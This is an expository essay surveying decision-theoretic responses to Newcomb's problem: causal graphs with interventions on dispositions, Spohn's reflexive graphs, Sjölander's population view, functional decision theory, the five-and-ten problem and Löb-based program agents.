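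They propose to treat Newcomb's problem similarly, with an abstract version of the agent's action coming before the predictor fills the box. This requires a second ordering of events in addition to physical time, which they call logical time. In a physical simulation of the game, the predictor fills the box before the agent acts, but in logical time the conclusion of the agent's reasoning comes before both. This doesn't require sending anything into the past, since the predictor may have worked out the conclusion by running the same computation. The proposal still needs an explanation of how an agent could learn the order of events in logical time. The usual rules for causal graphs help little because they work poorly when one variable is just a less detailed description of another.

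## Modelling predictors with causal graphs that run only forward in time

A causal graph whose arrows all run forward in time can model Newcomb's problem with a predictor of any accuracy, because the agent's disposition causes both the forecast and the action. One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept this graph, but they disagree about which of its variables the agent should think of itself as setting.

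### Three evaluations on one graph

Suppose again that two thirds of agents are disposed to one-box, that agents always act on their disposition, and that the forecast matches the disposition 99% of the time. There are at least three ways to calculate what each choice is worth.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the action | $663,333 | $664,333 |
| Condition on the action | $990,000 | $11,000 |
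| Intervene on the disposition | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The first two rows are the calculations of CDT and EDT. Intervening on the disposition, unlike intervening on the action, leaves the arrow from disposition to action in place. If we set the disposition to one-boxing, the agent one-boxes and the predictor, reading the new disposition, fills the box with 99% probability. Conditioning on the action gives the same figures because the disposition can be inferred from the action with certainty, and the disposition determines the probability of each forecast.

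The last two rows no longer match exactly if agents sometimes slip. Suppose a disposition produces the matching action only 95% of the time. Someone who one-boxes might then be a two-boxer who slipped, so conditioning on one-boxing gives about $964,872, while setting the disposition to one-boxing gives $990,050. The first figure also depends on how common the one-boxing disposition is. If only half of agents had it, the first figure would fall to $941,000 and the second would not change. One-boxing still has a much higher expected payoff on both calculations.

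### Adding a gene

The gap is larger if something earlier affects both the disposition and the payoff. Suppose half of all agents carry a gene, and 90% of carriers but only 10% of non-carriers are disposed to one-box. The gene also causes an illness that costs carriers $2,000,000 whatever they choose. For simplicity, assume again that dispositions always produce the matching action.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Better choice |
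|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the action | −$500,000 | −$499,000 | Two-boxing |
| Condition on the action | −$810,000 | −$189,000 | Two-boxing |
| Intervene on the disposition | −$10,000 | −$989,000 | One-boxing |

Someone who one-boxes has a 90% chance of carrying the gene, so conditioning on one-boxing subtracts $1,800,000 from the expected payoff for the illness. Conditioning on two-boxing subtracts only $200,000. Either intervention leaves the chance of carrying the gene at 50%, so the expected cost of the illness is $1,000,000 for both choices. But the forecast is causally downstream of the disposition, so intervening on the disposition still changes the contents of the box.

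An evidential decision theorist might reply, as in the usual defense of smoking, that an agent who has noticed her own disposition already has whatever evidence it provides about the gene. But here the same defense favors two-boxing, because an agent who knows her disposition has also learned all that her choice could tell her about the forecast, and so expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes.

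Intervening on the disposition is attractive because it supports both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the gene case. It also makes the verdict depend on what the predictor examines. If the predictor tests only for the gene, changing the disposition does not change the prediction, and the better disposition is to take both boxes.

### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

Spohn argued in the 1970s that agents should assign no probabilities to their own options, and he was a committed two-boxer from 1976. He later came to think that two-boxers were being self-pitying when they complained about rewards for irrationality. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that a causal decision theorist can and should take one box.

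His model separates an action from the decision situation behind it, the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. A reflexive decision graph includes this situation as a node, which ordinary decision graphs leave out, and each action has a decision node as its only direct cause. A decision node can also have other effects. For example, people's intentions show in their faces and gestures before they act on them.

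Spohn introduces the idea with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you sick for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You can foresee that by noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you cannot form the intention. Spohn thinks you can, if you decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. Your decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness.

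Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the decision situation causing both the forecast and the choice. He contrasts this with a graph from Eells, in which an unknown earlier factor influences the forecast directly but influences the choice only through the decision situation. Spohn agrees that an agent in Eells's graph should take both boxes. A variant of the smoking case illustrates the difference. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

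To get advice about the choice itself, Spohn has to turn the reflexive graph back into an ordinary one:

1. He removes the decision node. The choice and the forecast are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them.
2. He points this arrow from the choice to the forecast, although the forecast came first.
3. He deletes every arrow that runs into the choice, as CDT requires. The new arrow runs out of the choice, so it survives.

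One-boxing now has the higher expected payoff. Spohn calls the backward arrow a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause that he removed in the first step. In the full graph, every arrow still runs forward.

The argument depends on the second step. Under Spohn's general rule for removing a node, the new arrow would run from the earlier event to the later one, step 3 would delete it, and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn makes an exception because an arrow to a later side effect of the decision would survive, and he sees no reason why timing should matter. But a two-boxer can also treat earlier and later side effects alike, by first deleting the arrow from the decision to the choice. The decision node is then no longer a common cause, so removing it leaves no arrow between the choice and the forecast. Spohn gives a reason for treating both kinds of side effect alike, but no independent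 reason for doing it his way.

Spohn's treatment of self-knowledge raises a further difficulty, because he requires the agent to be certain of her present decision situation. Given that certainty, her choice is no better evidence of the forecast in his graph than in Eells's. He gets a different result by leaving the certainty out of the probabilities she calculates with. This makes sense if she is settling the decision situation itself, but much less sense if it is already settled and she is working out what to do in it.

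Spohn considers a related worry. In the toxin puzzle the agent must decide early, but someone in Newcomb's problem may first hear of the game when she is standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along just by being rational, and that she discovers the commitment by deliberating. Similarly, people can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. The account requires that she actually was committed, because if she discovers that she was not, Spohn's graph gives her no reason to commit now.

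In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer and Viger (2019) compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left the club. A rational person's intentions fit together over time, so a choice is part of a longer process that includes the states the predictor read. This makes it less arbitrary to treat the earlier state and the later choice as one decision. But a person whose intentions fit together might still have been a two-boxer throughout.

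### Nodes for how each variable is determined

A disposition is a rather loose notion, and Spohn's decision situations are looser still. MacDermott and colleagues replace them with mechanised causal graphs, which are more exact. These graphs have two nodes for every variable, one for its value and one for the mechanism that determines the value. The mechanism for an action is the agent's decision rule, which specifies the probability of each action given what the agent observes. The mechanism for a forecast is the method the predictor uses to make it.

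In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's decision rule to its action and to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the forecast. CDT intervenes on the action, and EDT conditions on it. A third kind of agent intervenes on its decision rule and one-boxes, because the rule affects both the action and the forecast.

MacDermott and colleagues also describe the data needed for each calculation. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents and record their choices and payoffs. For CDT, an experimenter would assign actions at random from outside the system, so that the predictor could not foresee them. For the third calculation, the experimenter would assign decision rules at random and then let the predictor make its prediction. All three experiments are possible and involve only forward causation. They would give different answers about the value of one-boxing,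 so an agent still has to decide which experiment resembles its own situation.

### Sjölander: choosing a theory for a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts the important node further back, at the decision theory the agent follows. His models consist of structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term for all other influences. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, and a probability distribution over those values describes a population of agents. A separate variable holds each agent's subjective model of the world, so the equations distinguish the payoff an agent expects from the payoff it would actually get.

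For Newcomb's problem, he draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast. Background factors such as age, sex and education may also influence the forecast. He draws no arrow from the choice to the forecast because the forecast comes first, and he considers such an effect logically impossible. Dummett and Price would dispute that, but the model works without the arrow.

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without defining "better". His own measure takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow a given theory, perhaps through education, and who wants the highest average payoff. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. The average payoff under a theory is then

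x × P(two-boxing) + z × (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing))

where both probabilities are those that would hold if everyone followed the theory. Everyone who follows CDT takes both boxes. Everyone who follows EDT takes one, as long as forecasts and choices are well enough correlated in the population. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast. Under CDT the population gains x per person and loses Δ × z, so CDT does better when

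Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If Δ is one half, a population that follows EDT is better off by $499,000 on average.

Δ can be zero even when the predictor is accurate. Suppose the predictor looks only at people's education, and its forecasts are right for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. An evidential decision theorist who knows this will take one box. But if the policy-maker made everyone an evidential decision theorist, their education would stay the same, and so would the forecasts. Δ would be zero, and each of them would give up $1,000 for nothing. Here the predictor examines something upstream of the variable that the policy-maker changes, as it did when it tested only for the gene.

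A policy-maker could also promote a theory that tells people to randomize. Sjölander shows that the best probability of two-boxing may lie strictly between zero and one, at a point where a small increase in it raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by x/z times that increase. In a simpler case, where the predictor always forecasts the likelier act, people who two-box 49% of the time get the million every time, plus an average of $490.

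Sjölander also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory, in which the agent chooses the act that she expects to have the best effect in her own case. He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect across a population. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%. If everyone follows CDT as he defines it, everyone smokes and 40% of them regret it. If they all follow personal decision theory and know how smoking would affect them, only the 60% who benefit will smoke.

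Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is the best theory for a population if the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and a theory influences payoffs only through the acts it leads to. The first assumption is very strong. It requires each agent to know exactly what each act would bring her, so it is unsurprising that such agents do well. Most causal decision theorists would also say that their theory was always about the individual agent's prospects, and Sjölander suspects that some of them see it this way. In Newcomb's problem the two theories agree anyway, because two-boxing adds x whatever the forecast was.

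Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because a theory can also influence payoffs through the forecast. The measure might then only reflect which theory the predictor favours. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives an extreme example, in which a government tortures everyone who accepts functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's rival to CDT. A commenter objects that one can invent a world like this to make any theory look bad, so the example counts against none of them. Sjölander's model is fairer because it assumes that if two theories lead everyone to the same act, they also lead to the same forecasts. The predictor therefore responds to what people would do and not to their reasons, which makes his comparison informative about which theory to teach. A two-boxer can fully accept this comparison, since teaching people to one-box before the predictor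 examines them is an ordinary cause of full boxes.

### Where does the choice take place?

These proposals all gain their one-boxing results by moving the intervention to an earlier node. Whether CDT permits this is a matter of dispute. Some of its defenders think that the theory gives the wrong answer only when people apply it too late, and they set out the game as a timeline:

1. The agent starts in a state that determines what it will choose.
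2. The predictor examines that state and forecasts the choice.
3. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
4. The agent hears the rules and deliberates.
5. The agent chooses and collects its money.

On this view, the agent's algorithm can return only one answer, so the agent has nothing left to choose by the time it deliberates. Applying a decision theory at that point is like applying one to billiard balls. If there is a choice to analyze, it must come before the forecast, and CDT applied there favors one-boxing. Treating the later act as free changes the problem, because it makes the agent impossible to predict.

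Critics of CDT reply that the agent runs its algorithm when it deliberates, whether or not the result was inevitable. The agent does not know the result until it has finished, and it is deciding how many boxes to take, not which algorithm to be. A theory that tells the agent which algorithm to be may be a good one, but it is no longer CDT, which by definition intervenes on the act under consideration.

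The critics have the stronger argument. If a determined outcome leaves no room for choice, moving back to the agent's initial state does not help, because earlier events determined that state too. The agent also isn't deliberating at that point, since it has not yet heard of the game. The defenders are right that an intervention on the later act describes a choice the predictor could not have foreseen. But this is a reason to doubt whether CDT's supposition suits the case, so it is an odd defense of CDT.

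The defenders also suggest keeping the later act as the choice but removing the combinations in which the forecast is wrong. With a fallible predictor, all four combinations are possible and have to stay. Even with an infallible one, the shortened model makes the contents of the box depend on the choice, and a causal decision theorist will ask what justifies that dependence when the causal graph has no arrow from the choice to the contents.

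### What to be and what to do

Two-boxers object that every version of the upstream intervention answers the question of what sort of agent to be, while someone standing in front of the boxes needs to know what to do. These questions can have different answers. A two-boxer may sincerely wish she had been the kind of person who takes one box, as *Decision theory and “winning”* has her admit, without agreeing that taking one box now would be sensible, because her present choice cannot change how the predictor treated her.

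Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory* about supposing that a decision theory recommends a different act. If the theory recommended something else, everyone in history who followed it would have acted differently, so the supposition covers more than what the agent does next.

Nobody disputes the value of committing in advance. If an agent can bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, she raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so under CDT she should pay up to $979,000 for the chance. After the examination, the same commitment would only lose her $1,000, so under CDT she should refuse it even if it were free. CDT can therefore recommend becoming an agent who does not follow CDT, depending on whether the offer comes before or after the examination. Some critics regard this as a flaw, but a theory of rational action can consistently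 imply that being irrational is sometimes beneficial, just as it can be beneficial to take a pill that makes one immune to threats.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes such a commitment as one in which the agent turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything based on what it knows and wants. The success of commitments is therefore weak evidence about how an *uncommitted* agent should choose. One-boxers must also claim that an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, even though she did not bind herself.

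That claim is popular. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers turned out to be evidential decision theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor puts a million in it, and after some discussion many agreed that the argument would still apply if both boxes were transparent.

For someone who designs or trains an agent, the practical question is which decision rule to install. If a programmer expects a predictor to inspect the program, CDT recommends installing a one-boxing rule, because the rule causes the forecast. If the program then one-boxes because the programmer built it to, its behavior is no evidence that it would be right to one-box for reasons of its own.

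### Boxes seen before the choice

With transparent boxes, the agent's choice depends on what it sees, which depends on the forecast. If the forecast also depended directly on the choice, the graph would contain a loop. An agent could also make accurate prediction impossible by taking one box if and only if the million is missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond *to a full box*. The forecast then depends on the agent's decision rule, and the choice depends on that rule and on what the agent sees, so all the arrows run forward in time.

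An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million nearly always finds the box empty. Its expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million can still take the $1,000 if the box is empty, so its expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Before the game, the second rule therefore has the higher expected winnings.

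But once the agent sees a full box, choosing a rule instead of an act does not by itself change the decision. The million is there under either rule, and the rule of taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. To take one box, the agent must also compare the rules as if it had not seen what is in the box. MacDermott and colleagues call an agent that does this updateless. EDT takes the observation into account, so it recommends two-boxing here, although it recommends one-boxing when the box is sealed.

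Ignoring the observation can be very hard to defend. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case in which the last person alive must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box costs a fee. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, which the predictor put there because it forecast that she would take the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The best rule to have had beforehand is to take the left-hand box, because someone with that rule saves the fee and almost never finds a bomb. But she can see the bomb, and following the rule will kill her. An updateless agent still takes the left-hand box. One may treat this as keeping a commitment that one's past self would have made, but the woman made no commitment, and the people who would have benefited from it are other possible versions of herself.

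### Copies with no earlier node in common to set

The prisoner's dilemma between copies raises a different problem. MacDermott and colleagues describe two players who run identical source code. The code is a common cause of both decision rules, and each rule produces its own player's act. All the arrows run forward, but neither player's rule causes the other's, so if a player intervenes on its own rule, the other's stays the same and defecting pays $1,000 more.

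| | Sealed boxes | Transparent boxes, million visible | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the action | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Condition on the action | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the decision rule, ignoring observations | One-box | One-box | Defect |

The intervention that secures the million against a predictor therefore fails against a copy, although the payoffs are the same. Intervening one step further back, on the shared source code, would change both players at once and give cooperation the higher payoff. But the source code is the programmer's decision, and each player is only one of its products. If we may always intervene on whichever earlier node gives the result we want, we are no longer using the graph to guide the choice.

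Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, each containing a double of everyone in the other. If he throws a stone at a bird in his half, his double throws one too, and a second bird dies. He says that he "quasi-causes" the second death. He accepts that this is not true causation but thinks it is just as good for getting things done. In a graph restricted to forward physical causes, no arrow connects the two throws, and neither thrower can affect whatever made the halves match. Functional decision theory handles such cases by having the agent choose the output of its decision algorithm. According to a summary published by MIRI, the agent picks the output that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm.

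## Control through the output of an algorithm

Leslie's two stone-throwers cannot affect each other, but each could learn what the other does by observing his own action. Some critics of CDT base an account of control on cases like this. They hold that an agent controls everything that depends on what its decision algorithm returns, wherever that algorithm runs. This includes the agent's own act, the acts of its exact copies, and the forecast of a predictor that has simulated it accurately.

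The account relies on logical dependence, in which an outcome depends on the answer that an algorithm gives. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display affects the other, and the displays would match even if two civilizations with no common history had built the calculators. If one calculator occasionally malfunctions, its display is still good evidence of what the other shows.

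### Choosing the output of a program with no input

Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, writes Newcomb's problem as a short computer program, world(), which does the following:

1. It puts $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. It runs the agent's program, agent(). If the answer is 1, for one-boxing, it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the answer is 2, it leaves the box empty.
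3. It runs agent() again and pays out the contents of the opaque box, plus the $1,000 if the answer is 2.

This program takes no input, so its code alone determines the payoff. The two calls to agent() are part of that code rather than inputs, since each could be replaced with the agent's own code. No part of the program would then stand out as the part that the agent can vary.

In a second version, the predictor at step 2 runs a different program, agent2(). Its code looks nothing like the agent's, but the agent knows that both programs give the same answer. An agent that searched the world for its own code would find it only at step 3 and would overlook the forecast at step 2.

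A third version, world3(action), makes this mistake even more tempting. It takes the agent's choice as an input and uses it at step 3, while the predictor still runs agent2() at step 2. The payoff now depends explicitly on the action, as in the programs AIXI considers. If the agent varies the input and holds agent2() fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever agent2() returns. Nesov recommends replacing the input with agent(), so that the program has no inputs again, then working out from the code everything that depends on the agent's answer.

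The agent chooses its output by looking for proofs. It can prove that the world pays $1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 and $1,000 if agent() returns 2. Its designer wrote it to return 1 once it finds such a proof.

Since the agent returns 1, half of what it has proved is about something that never happens. In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so it is also true that if agent() returns 2, the world pays $5,000,000. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot prove it. To prove it, the agent would normally first have to prove that it will not return 2, which it usually cannot do before choosing. The options it rejects therefore look to the agent like consistent possible worlds, although they are not.

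Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent acts on the world from every place where its answer makes a difference. He credits Vladimir Slepnev with an algorithm that finds the proofs it needs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so the method works in at least one nontrivial case.

### Two interventions in the twin case

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0.

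In a causal graph of this game, the two actions are separate nodes with no arrow between them. Intervening on one twin's action leaves unchanged the probability p that the other twin cooperates, so CDT gives these values:

- Cooperating: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- Defecting: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. For example, if p is one half, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2. But twins who both cooperate actually get 2 each, while twins who both defect get 1 each.

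Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, and functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Soares developed later, intervene on a different node. This node, F, represents what the decision algorithm returns in the situation at hand. Arrows run from F to every act, copy or simulation that computes the answer. The agent sets F to each possible answer in turn, follows all the arrows, and returns the answer with the highest expected payoff:

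U(a) = Σ P(y | do(F = a)) × V(y)

This applies Pearl's rule to F instead of the action. Unlike a player's own decision rule, F has no location or date, so setting it changes what both players do. The causal arrows still run forward in time, but the arrows out of F represent logical dependence.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Set one twin's action | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Set F, with an exact copy | 2 | 1 |
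| Set F, with a player who matches the agent 80% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 |

As the last row shows, cooperating can be better even if the other player is not an exact copy. If the players make the same choice with probability m, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2m and defecting has one of 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m exceeds 75%. With the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, the threshold is again only 50.05%.

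Strangers may not meet even the lower threshold. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that defecting is correct in a prisoner's dilemma where neither player knows much about how the other decides. A functional decision theorist can often agree, because such players have little reason to think their choices depend on the same algorithm.

The timing of a change to the agents also matters. Soares and Fallenstein accept that someone who can rewrite only one twin after the copying should make it defect, because the two will then run different algorithms. Before the copying, a CDT agent would make itself a cooperator, since both copies would inherit the change. If it doesn't, each copy will treat the other as independent and see no reason to become a cooperator.

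FDT also treats predictors differently from genes. In the smoking case, the gene does not compute anyone's decision, so no arrow runs from F to the gene, and the chance of cancer is the same for either output. FDT therefore recommends both smoking and one-boxing. To show the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent, before any cancer has spread, a binding commitment to give up smoking. The agent would refuse it but would accept an early commitment to take one box. Two-boxers can agree, since they already accept the value of committing before the prediction is made.

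### Controlling a distant copy

Suppose that two copies of a deterministic program are in simulated rooms many light-years apart, with identical inputs and a whiteboard each. If one copy wants certain words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it can write them on its own. It cannot make the two boards differ. Some one-boxers conclude that each copy controls what the other writes, although neither has any causal influence on the other. They think that CDT goes wrong in the twin case because it considers outcomes in which the copies act differently, which cannot happen.

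They extend this reasoning to the past. Suppose someone stores a copy of the program on Monday, and the original makes a choice on Friday. The copy will make the same choice if it is later run with Friday's inputs. What the program would do with those inputs was already settled on Monday. But if a deterministic agent can ever choose freely, the original chose freely on Friday, and in doing so it chose something that had been true since Monday. It did not change the past. Nobody in a deterministic world can replace one future with another either, and we still say that people control some of what will happen.

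Some functional decision theorists accept these predictions and also recommend cooperating, but they hold that the decision procedure controls both whiteboards and that neither copy controls the other. Similarly, if two people use different calculators to check whether 7 divides 1331, neither calculator controls the other's answer.

They add that a decision procedure is much smaller than a person. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it. Each may reason in the same way about the other and decide to join the hunt. But if they were offered a bonus for drawing identical pictures, they would probably fail to win it, because what people draw depends on memories and tastes that they don't share. Similarly, a predictor may know that a woman will one-box without knowing what she would draw. The predictor has worked through her decision procedure without reproducing the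 whole person, so these theorists say that the procedure, rather than the whole person, controls the forecast.

For exact copies, the disagreement is about words. Both sides expect the whiteboards to match, and "you" can refer to one copy or to both. When people are only somewhat alike, it is more useful to talk about the procedure, because we then have to ask which part of their reasoning they share. Someone who thinks "I control what people like me do" may expect too much from the resemblance.

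The two views may really differ about events that happened before anything ran the algorithm. On the second view, a procedure controls only what comes after one of its runs. Nothing was computing Suzie's decision in 10 million BC, so it seems that she should raise her hand in Ahmed's bet on the past. Those who think we can control the past would tell her to lower it. Defenders of the second view could reply that her bet is about what the ancient state of the world *leads to*, and that this depends on what her algorithm returns. But then the bet depends on a logical consequence of that state, and the procedure still doesn't control the state itself.

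### Supposing something mathematically false

If a deterministic algorithm returns "one box" for a certain input, that is a mathematical truth. To evaluate two-boxing, a functional decision theorist has to suppose that this truth is false. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good models for such suppositions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide one.

Mathematicians sometimes suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT used this kind of supposition, then supposing that the algorithm returned "two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

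The supposition also creates a problem for the agent's probabilities. While making it, the agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But some of these axioms imply that the algorithm returns "one box", which the agent is supposing to be false. Its degrees of belief therefore break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty must be certain too. Schwarz also asks whether an algorithm that gave a different answer in one problem would still give the same answers in others. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

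Suppose that both twins in the twin case have defected. Since they run the same program on the same input, one can prove that if the first had cooperated, the second would have cooperated too. But one can also prove that the second would still have defected, because the program's code returns "defect". FDT has to use the first conditional and disregard the second. Soares and Fallenstein admit that they have no satisfactory general method for separating the two, and Demski and Garrabrant later listed this among the major open problems in the field.

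Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT faces the same difficulty, because it imagines the agent's act changing while the output of its decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees, saying that when we ask what would happen if an agent took one box, we imagine that its decision function returns one-boxing. He is right about a single agent, and a causal decision theorist could use Lewis's small miracles to deal with twins. A misfiring neuron might make one twin cooperate, which would break a law of nature but not a law of logic. FDT therefore makes the more extreme supposition. This doesn't settle which supposition should guide the choice, since a twin who deliberates normally has no reason to think that one of its neurons has misfired.

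Schwarz wonders why FDT does not use a milder supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This may be false, but it is possible. It would work against a predictor who has examined the agent, but not against a copy, because it leaves the copy's disposition unchanged.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that evaluates its options by proof can also go wrong when no copy or predictor is involved. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Its program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it would get more money by taking the $10.

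The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. With □P meaning "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

If one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then one can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find a proof, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
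2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by the same reasoning.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that it would get nothing by taking it. The proof contains no false statements, but its conclusion is true only because the agent turns down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Learning more would therefore not help the agent.

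A recent correction to a published example involves the same trap. Critch and colleagues described a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by the rule "defect if my cooperation implies your defection", and said that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that it defects against every program if its search for a proof is long enough. The program defects if it finds a proof that either it or its opponent defects. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

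Several repairs work in limited settings. In one that Nesov mentions, the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. If its proof system is consistent, the agent can never prove that it will not take an action, so it cannot use that fact to show that the action is bad.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and chooses the first option it can prove leads to one of them. This agent would take the $10. If it could prove that taking the $5 pays $10, it would take the $5 and get $5, which contradicts the proof, so a consistent system contains no such proof. The method works less well for evaluating other programs. If a program always answers "low", one can prove that it never answers "medium", and therefore that answering "medium" would lead to the best outcome, even if "high" is actually better. They ask whether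 a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent. The method also needs a proof of what each option leads to, which is often unavailable when outcomes depend on chance.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own choice isn't enough either. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent is confident that it will take the path on the left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore associates going right with the other effects of the damage, and goes left to avoid them. Making the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it cannot foresee, would show it what really happens, but only when its acts are unpredictable. If it applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code, an occasional random theft might not hurt its chances, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a settled policy of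 stealing would lose it the job.

### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

FDT also requires the agent to know which parts of the world depend on its answer. This can be hard to recognize, because two programs may compute the same function in different programming languages, or someone may have deliberately obscured the code of one of them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a search for proofs would in principle find these dependencies, since a proof of what follows from the agent's answer has to trace that answer through every copy. However, no real computer could complete the search as they define it.

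The problem is harder when another person reasons somewhat as the agent does, or has a rough idea of how the agent thinks, but does not run its algorithm. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control falls off sharply as the correlation weakens, but nobody has a formula for the decline. The description of the game gave the number in the 80% case above. In most real interactions, the agent would have to estimate it, and the estimate would largely determine whether the agent should cooperate.

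Players can sometimes cooperate without settling whether they run the same algorithm. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that read each other's code before a prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate if they search long enough for a proof, although neither checks whether the other is a copy. The theorem leads to a good outcome here, though it also explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. But FairBot has to see its opponent's code, and in Newcomb's problem normally only the predictor sees any code.

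### Does functional decision theory pay?

Even if someone solved these technical problems, Schwarz would reject FDT because of its recommendations. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, though not infallible. FDT can recommend refusing because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that he cannot prove this from premises that both sides accept.

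One commenter replies that FDT's recommendation depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. If exposure costs $100,000 and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, a policy of paying costs $1. A policy of refusing costs $100,000 each time the blackmailer targets a refuser by mistake, so refusing is better only if this happens to fewer than one refuser in 100,000. For most realistic blackmailers, FDT would therefore recommend paying. Schwarz answers that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer is still possible, and that FDT would then recommend that the man accept ruin to save a dollar.

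Other defenders split the problem into cases. If the blackmailer has made a mistake, everyone agrees that the man should pay. If the blackmailer has reasoned correctly, a man who would refuse never receives the demand, so "I have received it and I refuse" describes something impossible. This split shows where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't show that FDT is right. A man who receives the demand and refuses has met a blackmailer who made a mistake, and Schwarz thinks he should choose based on what he can see.

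In Schwarz's second example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Following FDT therefore makes him miserable, even though he already exists when he makes the choice.

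A commenter objects that the father cannot have faced the same choice unless his own existence also depended on the recommendation. The same would then have to be true of the grandfather, and so on. Schwarz replies that the man needs only some reason to believe that the choices were the same. The objection weakens the example, since a father with different incentives would have given the algorithm a different input. But a man could still be confident, perhaps wrongly, that his input was the same as his father's.

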